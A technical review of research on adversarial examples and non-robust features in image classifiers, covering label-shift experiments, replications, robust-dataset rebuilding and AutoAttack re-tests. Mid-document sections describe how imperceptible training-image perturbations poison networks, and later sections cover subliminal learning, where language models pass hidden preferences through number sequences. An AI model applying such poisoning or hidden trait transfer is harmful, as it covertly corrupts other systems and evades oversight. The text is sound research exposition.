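With a standard source network, the new network's answers matched the fragile patterns 2.7 times as often as they matched the visible class under the shifted labels. With an adversarially trained source network, the new network mostly learned the visible rule and did worse than guessing on the true labels. The attack therefore has to alter patterns that a standard network relies on, and running PGD on images and changing their labels isn't enough. The 25.2% in the second row is still well above chance, probably because of leakage, since an attack on a robust network acts mainly on robust features.

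### How much robust features leak

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear classifier on ordinary images and kept its ten class scores as features. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could prove that the features were robust. He then trained one new linear classifier on the random-target set and another on the shifted-label set, using only these ten scores per image.

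On ordinary test images, the classifier trained on the random-target set reached 23.5%, and the one trained on the shifted-label set reached 6.81%. Some robust information had therefore leaked into the random-target set. Goh found no sign of leakage in the shifted-label set, where the robust features pointed to the wrong class, as intended. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

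Goh gives the 23.5% as "out of 88%" and the 6.81% as "out of 44%". The second comparison is right, since the CIFAR-10 result for the shifted-label set is 43.7%. But 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet, and Goh tested on CIFAR-10, where the random-target set gives 63.3%. The correction makes the leakage look more important, because after subtracting 10 points for guessing from each figure, the robust linear features can account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter, rather than the sixth or so implied by 88%.

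Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because non-linear robust features might leak more. But it might also be too high, because he certified the features for an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half of what the attack used. By the formula for linear features in his other comment, a feature's worst-case value falls steadily as the budget grows, so a feature that only just passes at 0.25 would fail at 0.5. However, the 6.81% suggests that the attack left these features mostly intact. If it had reversed them, the classifier trained on the shifted-label set should have scored above 10%.

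In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of the main reasons they made the shifted-label set. They still concluded from the random-target set that PGD alters features of the data and that networks can learn from images whose labels look meaningless to people. In their view, only the shifted-label set shows that non-robust features are sufficient for classifying new images and that a network may prefer them to robust ones.

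### Choosing settings without a proper validation set

Researchers normally set aside part of the training data as a validation set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. That does not work here because images set aside from the random-target or shifted-label set also have changed labels, so a network that had learned to call dog shapes "frog" would do very well on them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best point. For the sets built with an adversarially trained network, accuracy on ordinary images fell as training went on, so stopping earlier would have given higher accuracies than the reported 25.2% and 5.8%.

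For each network, they also searched over 24 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and whether to randomly crop and flip the images. Without a meaningful validation set, such a search may favour settings that happen to suit the test images. Such luck could add only about a percentage point to accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images, but years of reusing the CIFAR-10 test set might add more.

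Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of slightly different images from the same ten classes. Networks trained on the shifted-label set scored 44%, the same as on the original test set, and networks trained on the random-target set scored 55%, about 8 points lower than on the original. Ordinary networks also lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and their original score predicts how much. Both groups of networks scored higher than this prediction, so overfitting to the test set is not a plausible explanation for their accuracy.

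### Replications

Crawford and colleagues report a January 2026 replication on CIFAR-10 in their appendix. Their networks reached 62.0% after training on the random-target set, almost the same as in 2019, and 33.4% after training on the shifted-label set, ten points lower than in 2019. Crawford and colleagues do not explain the ten-point drop. One possible cause is data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips). They used it for their main networks, whereas Ilyas and colleagues did not use it for the shifted-label set.

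Nakkiran replicated the shifted-label experiment in 2019 with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and attacks of only ten steps. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the original budget, the new network assigned the true label to 33.2% of ordinary test images and the shifted label to 27.3%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it assigned the true label to 23.7% and the shifted label to 40.4%.

The perturbations therefore carried label information in every replication, but the strength of the effect varied. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment, the new network's predictions followed the visible class more often than the non-robust features, so the preference for non-robust features that Engstrom and colleagues describe depends on the details of the attack. A larger perturbation budget does not guarantee a stronger effect. Nakkiran changed the architecture, the budget and the number of steps together, so the results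 don't show which of them mattered.

Mouton and colleagues also found the effect in medical images. They repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of these images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and accuracy was well above chance on all of them. For tissue samples (PathMNIST) it was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% after ordinary training. For chest X-rays with or without pneumonia it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures weight every class equally, so a network cannot raise its score by always predicting the most common class. However, they did not use a fixed shift, so leakage of robust features may account for part of the accuracy.

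None of these experiments shows by itself what the new network learns from the perturbed images. Some researchers object that it may simply copy the source network's behaviour. Nakkiran also constructed attacks that do not transfer, and a new network trained on the resulting images learned almost nothing about the true classes.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong classes

Nakkiran also drew a practical consequence from the shifted-label experiment. To a network, class names are arbitrary. Suppose we take the shifted-label set and move every label back by one class. A dog photo perturbed towards "frog" then has the label "dog" again, which is correct. The new network will learn exactly what it learned before, but with every answer moved back by one class. It used to recognise ordinary cats as "cat", and now it calls them "bird". In symbols, with $X^{Y\to Y+1}$ for an image of class $Y$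 perturbed towards the next class,

$$\text{train on }(X^{Y\to Y+1},\,Y+1)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{predict }Y,\qquad \text{train on }(X^{Y\to Y+1},\,Y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{predict }Y-1 .$$

So someone who can change every training image imperceptibly can make a network give shifted labels to 43.7% of ordinary images, even though all the training labels are correct. Under the same renaming, the 16.2% from the relabelled test set becomes the network's accuracy on true labels, so changing the training images this way would lower accuracy from 95.3% to about 16%. This would be a form of data poisoning, an attack on training data, and checking the labels by eye would not reveal it.

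At about the same time, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, achieved such a shift by a different method. They trained a separate network to produce noise for the training images, while simulating a classifier that learned from the noisy images. On MNIST, they trained the noise network to make the classifier mistake each digit for the next one. A classifier trained on the correctly labelled noisy digits mistook 79.7% of ordinary test digits for the next digit and classified only about 1.5% correctly. However, the noise could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which is not a small change.

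Two later papers tested poisoning with ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) perturbed each image towards a target class that depended only on its true class, and kept the true label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 15.70% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 94.62% after training on the original images. The lower figure is close to the 16% that follows from Nakkiran's argument, though the budget and the network were different.

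Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tried the same kind of poisoning on five architectures, training each from scratch on images with perturbations computed on a ResNet-18. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 6% and 7.3% for all five. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%, and to 3.57% when the limit on perturbation size was halved.

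Low accuracy alone does not show that the perturbations contained real features of the classes. Tao and colleagues also made one random noise pattern per class, unrelated to what the class looks like, and added it to every image of that class. A network trained on these images had an accuracy of 10.12% on ordinary test images, about the level of guessing, apparently because it had learned to recognise the noise, which the test images lacked. In a separate test with an ℓ2 budget, this method failed on one architecture, DenseNet-121. Tao and colleagues suggest that architectures may differ in which simple patterns they learn most readily.

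Better evidence comes from the mistakes that poisoned networks make. Fowl and colleagues found that these networks confused the same classes that the attack had paired. If the attack had pushed dog photos towards "cat" but left them labelled "dog", the new network classified ordinary cat photos as "dog". Random noise patterns would not produce this error, because they do not resemble anything in an ordinary cat photo.

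Fowl and colleagues also relabelled images from an untargeted attack with the wrong classes that the source network assigned to them. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 75.69% accuracy on ordinary images, up from 6.25% with the original labels. Only the labels had changed, so the perturbed images must have contained usable information about the wrongly assigned classes. The low accuracy with the original labels was therefore not just a result of the images differing too much from ordinary ones to be useful in training.

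The example of Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 weak clues, shows how the poisoning can work. If an attacker reverses the clues in the training data instead of at test time, a classifier learns that a negative average means $y=+1$ and misclassifies almost every ordinary input. Tao and colleagues proved, for a close variant, that the best classifier for the poisoned data makes more errors on ordinary data than the best classifier for the original data.

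They also proved that adversarial training limits the damage. Let $\hat x$ be the poisoned version of an image $x$. Since the poisoner moved the image by at most $\varepsilon$, the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat x$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training on the poisoned images minimises the right-hand side. A network that does well on everything near the poisoned images will also do well on the originals. In the experiments with a budget of 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy on ordinary images from 15.70% to 84.18%, close to the 85.18% it reaches on unpoisoned data. But the proof holds for any small perturbation, so we cannot infer from the success of this defence whether the poison consists of non-robust features.

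The attack is less dangerous than these figures suggest when the poisoner controls only part of the data. Fowl and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images clean and the rest poisoned. The networks reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone, so the poisoned images added little but did not spoil what the networks learned from the clean ones.

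Much of the later work therefore concerns people or companies that publish their own images and want to keep others from training on them. Researchers call images modified for this purpose "unlearnable examples". In a test on face recognition, Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy on the protected people from 86% to 8%. Researchers continue to look for ways around the protection, and two papers from 2026 deal with such weaknesses. *When Priors Backfire* concerns networks already trained on other data, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* concerns adversarial changes to the images during training.

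## Experiments that rebuild images from a network's internal features

The label-carrying experiments tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. If they could remove the non-robust features from the training images, standard training should produce a robust network, because there would be no non-robust features to learn.

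### Building the robust and non-robust sets

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Its answers depend on an image only through the numbers in the representation layer, which feed its final linear classifier. Write $g(x)$ for these numbers. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure is:

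1. Pick another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its class.
2. Change the pixels of $x_0$ by gradient descent until its representation matches that of $x$ as closely as possible:
$$x_r=\arg\min_{z\in[0,1]^d}\|g(z)-g(x)\|_2 .$$
3. Store $x_r$ with the label $y$.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with no limit on the total change. The source network was adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the resulting images form the robust set. Repeating the procedure with a standard source network produced the non-robust set, which served as a control.

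Suppose $x$ is a frog and $x_0$ is a truck. Small changes hardly affect a robust network's representation, so gradient descent has to alter the truck visibly, and the result looks somewhat like a frog. Small changes affect a standard network's representation much more, so the rebuilt image still looks like the truck, but its label is "frog". The non-robust set therefore resembles the random-target set, except that step 2 copies the whole representation of one particular frog photo instead of only raising the score for "frog".

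Ideally, a feature $f$ would be exactly as useful in the new set $\hat{\mathcal D}$ as in the original data if the source network uses it, and useless otherwise:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal D}}\big[y f(x)\big]=\begin{cases}\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[y f(x)\big]&\text{if the source network uses } f,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Matching the representations satisfies the first line, at least approximately. For the second line, Ilyas and colleagues assume that gradient descent does not change the features it is not optimising. These features start out uncorrelated with $y$ because $x_0$ is a random image, so under this assumption they stay uninformative.

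A linear example shows how this can fail. Suppose the source network uses a single feature $a^\top x$, and $b^\top x$ is some other feature, both with mean zero. Gradient descent moves $x_0$ along $a$ until $a^\top x_r=a^\top x$, which also changes $b^\top x_r$ unless $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. Because $x_0$ is independent of $y$, its contribution averages out, leaving

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,b^\top x_r\big]=\frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|_2^2}\;\mathbb E\big[y\,a^\top x\big].$$

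If the two sets of weights overlap, the second feature also predicts the label in the rebuilt images, and that feature may be non-robust. So images rebuilt from even a perfectly robust source network can still contain non-robust features.

### Results of standard training on each set

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with and without a PGD attack. They also built versions of both sets that start from random noise instead of a training image.

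| Training | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust set from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Standard, non-robust set from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

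Training on the robust set instead of the original images lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points but raises accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The non-robust set, which serves as the control, gives almost no robustness, so rebuilding the images is not enough on its own to produce this gain. The robust set still gives much less robustness than adversarial training, especially at the larger attack budget.

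The 87.7% may not come entirely from non-robust features. The starting images have random classes, as in the random-target set, and gradient descent can change them by any amount, so some robust information about the frog may end up in the truck image. The shifted-label set is still better evidence that non-robust features are useful on their own.

Training on a rebuilt set could also indirectly copy the source network's weights into a new network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks with other architectures on both sets, and got the same results. This matters for transfer because it means one architecture can learn features taken from another's representation layer.

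They also looked into why the network trained on the robust set is less robust than its source. Under attacks with a budget of 0.25, it correctly classified 77% of images from the robust set itself, 62% of test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48% of ordinary test images. The first drop, of 15 points, is a failure to generalise from training images to new ones. The second, of 14 points, comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. Too little data and imperfect rebuilding may therefore explain part of the shortfall.

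### Re-tests with stronger attacks

PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. Ilyas and colleagues tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a second loss function, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. Later researchers used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, built a robust dataset from a ResNet-50 that they had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They then trained four smaller convolutional networks on it in the standard way. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the four networks' accuracy ranged from 7% to 53% under PGD, but none exceeded 0.4% under AutoAttack.

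They traced the discrepancy to overconfidence. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which reaches the pixels through the network's class scores $z_j$. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbf 1[j=y],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $j$, and $\mathbf 1[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these differences are close to zero, and PGD has hardly any gradient to follow. A small change may still flip the answer, but PGD will not find it. The networks of Tsilivis and colleagues were extremely confident on nearly all test images, including those they got wrong. An adversarially trained network was, if anything, less confident than its accuracy warranted.

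Results from the separate attacks in AutoAttack support the same conclusion. The simplest of the four networks, trained on the robust set published by Ilyas and colleagues, kept 60% accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient. The other three attacks, including one that uses no gradients, each reduced its accuracy to below 0.1%. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same drop with their own training set, whose images they had optimised directly to make a simpler kind of model robust. A small convolutional network trained on that set had 67% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

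However, they trained without data augmentation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, pointed out that this departs from normal practice and repeated the AutoAttack test with augmentation. With the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was about 19%, three points below the PGD figure from Ilyas and colleagues. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it was about 12%, against 14% under PGD. So the original result was real but modest, and testing with PGD had overstated it only slightly.

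Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment in 2026, with augmentation and a source network adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used a 100-step targeted PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The network trained on the robust set had 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy, and a network given standard training on the non-robust set also had 2.0%.

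The table collects the CIFAR-10 results for networks trained in the standard way on a robust set. A range covers several architectures.

| Test | Attack | Budget | Augmentation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | PGD | ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | 21.85% |
| Li and colleagues | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | 18.9% |
| Li and colleagues | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.5 | No | 8.2% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.5 | No | 0.2–6.9% |
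| Li and colleagues | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Yes | 12.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues | PGD | ℓ∞, 3/255 | Yes | 42.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues | PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | 2.0% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | 0–0.4% |

### Why the re-tests disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in attack budget. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, for a total ℓ2 change of $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, about three and a half times the largest ℓ2 budget in the original experiment. At 3/255, the ℓ2 change can reach 0.65. A network could easily withstand many ℓ2 attacks of size 0.25 but almost no ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, so the 48.2% and the near-zero results do not contradict each other.

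The source network's training does not explain the failure at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues trained their source network against that attack, and it kept 61.6% accuracy, but a network trained on the images rebuilt from it kept almost none. Li and colleagues also saw no benefit from training the source against attacks of the same norm as the test attack. Under an ℓ∞ AutoAttack of 4/255, a network trained on their robust set had only 3.5% accuracy when the source was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 12.4% when it was trained against ℓ2 attacks.

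Augmentation has a large effect on robustness at smaller perturbation budgets. Li and colleagues trained networks on the same robust set with different augmentations. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 8.2% with no augmentation to 14.2% with random flips, 18.8% with random crops, and 20.8% with flips, crops and colour changes together. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose less, from 77.8% to 82.5%.

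This still leaves a gap between their 8.2% without augmentation and the even lower figures of Tsilivis and colleagues, who used the published robust set and almost the same ℓ2 budget. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data, while Tsilivis and colleagues allowed up to 2,000. On the training set that Tsilivis and colleagues designed themselves, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes, when the training loss had already reached zero, and the curves for the robust set looked very similar. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy under PGD, which may have favoured networks whose gradients had vanished.

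The lack of augmentation cannot fully explain Tsilivis and colleagues' results at 8/255, though. They also trained the same four architectures adversarially on ordinary images, again without augmentation, and these networks kept 19% to 35% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Data and network as causes of fragility

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability comes partly from the dataset, not only from standard training. The re-tests support this, since changing only the training images and keeping standard training raises accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5 from zero to about 19%, even under AutoAttack. They do not support the stronger claim that training on a dataset without non-robust features would be enough to make a network robust, at least if the rebuilt images are the best available approximation to such a dataset.

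Robustness does not require such a dataset either. Adversarial training uses the original images, with all their non-robust features, and yields much more robust networks. It adds information about how the network should respond to inputs just outside the data.

Li and colleagues infer that both the data and the network contribute to vulnerability, and that a defence may have to address both. Crawford and colleagues disagree about the reason for the shortfall, and conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged. They first considered whether networks trained on the robust set have flaws specific to a single network, which the set would not protect against. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, most successful attacks altered features of the data, according to their measure based on retrained copies of the network.

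To check this, they rebuilt the images again, using the network trained on the robust set as the source. If that network relied on robust features, the new images should have looked related to their labels, as in the robust set. Instead, they mostly looked like their starting images, as in the non-robust set. Crawford and colleagues judged the images by eye, which is weaker evidence than an accuracy figure. They saw the same result on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. There, too, training on the robust set gave far less robustness than adversarial training, with 12.7% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 63.2%.

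The fragile features could have come back in two ways. The rebuilt images may still contain fragile patterns, because changing a robust feature also changes any non-robust feature that overlaps with it, as in the linear example. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier evidence, including work by Springer and colleagues, that robust and non-robust features are closely entangled. Alternatively, the images may contain no fragile patterns, but the network may respond to their robust patterns through a fragile function. This is consistent with Nakkiran's argument about twin features, since a robust feature and its fragile twin agree on every image in the set, and nothing in standard training favors the robust one.

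Crawford and colleagues lean towards the second account. They argue that a feature depends on how a network processes its input and that the dataset does not uniquely determine it. If they are right, shared data can only partly explain why attacks transfer between two architectures, which would also have to turn the same patterns into similarly fragile functions.

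## Experiments that test rival explanations

In the label-carrying experiments, the source network determined how each training image changed, and each label matches its prediction for the changed image. A new network might therefore learn to imitate the source, whether or not the images contain patterns that belong to the data. It is also possible that most attacks exploit flaws of one trained network, in which case shared patterns in the data would explain little of the vulnerability.

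### Learning from another network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% accuracy on test images. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, replaced each label with the network's prediction, and discarded every image the network had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A second ResNet-18, trained from new random weights on these images alone, classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

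Wallace calls this a form of distillation, or training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The wrong labels came from a trained network, so they carry information about what that network learned. In his view, the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case, and this kind of learning does not require the perturbations.

The training images can come from a different task. Wallace trained a small convolutional network to classify MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy, then ran it on pictures of clothing and used its predictions as labels. A dress, for example, was labeled "8". Wallace then trained a new network only on the clothing pictures and these labels, and it classified 91.04% of real MNIST test digits correctly. When Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of MNIST, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

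He also tested a case with no pattern to learn. He scattered 32 points at random in a unit square, gave each a random label and trained a small network until it had memorised them. He then attacked the points, moving each coordinate by up to 0.12, and trained a new network on the successful attacks with their wrong labels. The new network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels, where guessing would average 16. The analogy with images is loose. With 32 random points in a unit square, the nearest neighbour is only about 0.09 away on average, so an attack can move a point all the way to its neighbour. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 to a photograph covers only a small part of the distance to any other photograph.

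Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying the source's weights, because their experiments also work when it has a different architecture. They argued that it can only be learning to use the same features, as they had claimed. They explain Wallace's first experiment in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such labels then learns the same association, which often holds in ordinary frog photos.

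That explains the 49.7% well, since a network's mistakes tend to follow real resemblances between classes. It less obviously explains the result for the clothing pictures, which contain no digits, although a network trained on digits presumably responds to some of their edges and strokes. The reply also assumes that networks without common weights can copy only features that are useful for the data and present in the images. Wallace's experiments don't test this across architectures, because the old and new networks in each experiment had the same design, but more recent work on a different kind of copying does.

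### Copying through shared starting weights

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a student network trained on a teacher network's outputs picks up traits with no visible connection to those outputs. Their simplest demonstration uses MNIST. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times with a fully connected network that has ten outputs for digit scores and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning.

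1. Give the teacher and the student the same random starting weights.
2. Train the teacher to read digits, using only its ten digit scores. Its extra outputs change as well, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.
4. Test the student's ten digit scores on real digits.

The student was trained without any digit images or digit labels, yet it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

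A short calculation shows why. Write $\Delta$ for the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and $J(x)$ for the matrix that gives the effect of a small weight change on the extra outputs for an image $x$. As long as $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step points in the direction

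$$d=\mathbb E_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta=\mathbb E_x\big[\|J(x)\Delta\|_2^2\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

The student's first step therefore moves its weights towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever images it trains on. Later steps don't have this guarantee, but Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's updates still pointed slightly towards better digit reading. When they removed that component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%.

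The calculation works only if the student and teacher start from the same weights. Otherwise, the gap between the networks is large, the approximation fails, and nothing links the student's steps to what the teacher has learned. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured 75.2% accuracy on MNIST with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, also found that a student stays at chance when its teacher started from a different seed.

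This kind of copying happens even when what the teacher learned is false. Madl trained teachers on digits with scrambled labels, and their students picked up the scrambled labels. If label carrying worked the same way, it would not be evidence about patterns in images. But Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Wallace all trained their new networks from fresh random weights, and the MNIST effect disappears under that condition. Engstrom and colleagues were therefore right to rule out copying through the weights.

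### Copying between networks with different weights

It is harder to settle whether useful patterns in the images are the only thing that different networks can copy from each other. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) varied which parts of the network the MNIST student shares with its teacher. They treated the final layer as two heads, one for the digit scores and one for the extra outputs. When the student shared both heads with the teacher and there were enough extra outputs, it still beat chance after they gave all its hidden layers new random weights. This held even when the teacher was fully connected and the student was convolutional. When they gave the student a new random digit head, it stayed at chance in every test.

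The student never trains its digit head, and a random head cannot turn the teacher's internal representation into digit scores, however well the student copies it. The failure with different starting weights may therefore come partly from the untrained last layer, and it does not prove that nothing passed between the hidden layers. In a label-carrying experiment, the new network trains its last layer on the labels, so it does not need to share a head with the source.

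The convolutional student is the closest available test of the reply to Wallace, but it supports only half of that reply. The two networks had no hidden weights in common, so the student must have copied the teacher's function. But the training images were pure noise, so the information about digits came from the teacher's responses to them. A network can therefore acquire useful features from another network of a different design without training on images that contain the corresponding patterns.

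Copying the teacher is much easier in this setting than through labels alone. The student received ten or fifty precise numbers per noise image and shared both heads with the teacher, whereas a label names only one of ten classes. Engstrom and colleagues also cite an earlier, failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random inputs. Still, success across architectures does not by itself prove that perturbed images contain features of the data.

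Copying between unlike networks is also weak in language models. In the usual experiment, researchers train a teacher model to favour some animal and have it write sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers and check whether it favours the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the transfer requires shared starting weights, because the teacher turns its preference into numbers much as a random network would, and only a network with the same structure can recover the preference from them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill, counting letters, failed to transfer to a student built on a different base model, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

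Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that subliminal learning does not strictly require shared starting weights. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much the student's probability of naming that animal rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
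|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same start, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different start, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

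Pythia and OLMo are families of small language models. In Pythia, sharing starting weights mattered more than sharing the order of the training data. In OLMo, the preference passed somewhat more readily between models with the same training text than between models with the same starting weights. So some of what passes between these models seems to depend on what they learned from shared data.

Madl proposes a mechanism for one such case. He trained teachers to favour a single word, such as "seven", and removed that word from the student's training targets. The student's probability of the word still rose from below 0.01% to about 50%, because the output layer represents related words with similar weights. Raising the probabilities of "eight" and "nine" therefore raises that of "seven" too. Removing this overlap from the student's output layer cut the probability to below 0.1%. Madl argues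 that language models converge on such arrangements of weights, so this kind of transfer does not depend on the starting weights. As in the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, a signal can pass between different networks where training has made them similar.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes subliminal learning in language models to a fixed shift in their internal activity, but reports that this account does not explain the MNIST version. The two effects may have different causes, which limits the comparison with images.

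Attack transfer is stronger evidence against copying than any of these comparisons. The same perturbations fool networks trained independently on ordinary photographs with human labels. Those networks received nothing from the source network, so copying cannot explain the transfer, though it might explain why a new network learns from perturbed images.

### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran looked for attacks that work on one network and no other. In his account, the gradient that PGD follows has two parts. One part changes patterns that belong to the target class. For example, an attack meant to make a classifier label a dog as an airplane may make the photo bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. The other part is specific to the attacked network, and Nakkiran tried to keep only that part.

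He trained the network $f$ that he wanted to fool and ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ of the same design, all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, his attack minimises

$$L(f,x',t)\;+\;\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

over all images $x'$ within the budget. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, as ordinary PGD does. The second term keeps the other ten networks on the right class. Each step follows the gradient of the sum and then returns to within the budget.

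Nakkiran tested for transfer with a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of attack. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2.

| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the attacked images, true labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
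| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fools the target network $f$ almost every time but rarely fools a network outside the ensemble. Flaws specific to one network therefore exist around nearly every image, and an attacker who looks for them can find them. He concluded that standard PGD finds features, but that "bugs are abundant as well".

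The experiment also counts against the idea that the new network only copies $f$. The new labels agree with $f$'s answers equally well on Nakkiran's images and on ordinary PGD images. If that agreement were enough to train a new network, both sets should have worked equally well, but they did not. Engstrom and colleagues made this point in their reply to Wallace.

However, the second term in Nakkiran's loss raises the ten networks' confidence in the true class, so it may strengthen fragile patterns of that class as well as remove features of the target class. In the shifted-label set, those strengthened patterns would occur with the wrong label, along with the visible shape. The new network could then learn the shifted rule from both the patterns and the shape, so the 2.5% alone does not show that the images contain no usable patterns of the target class.

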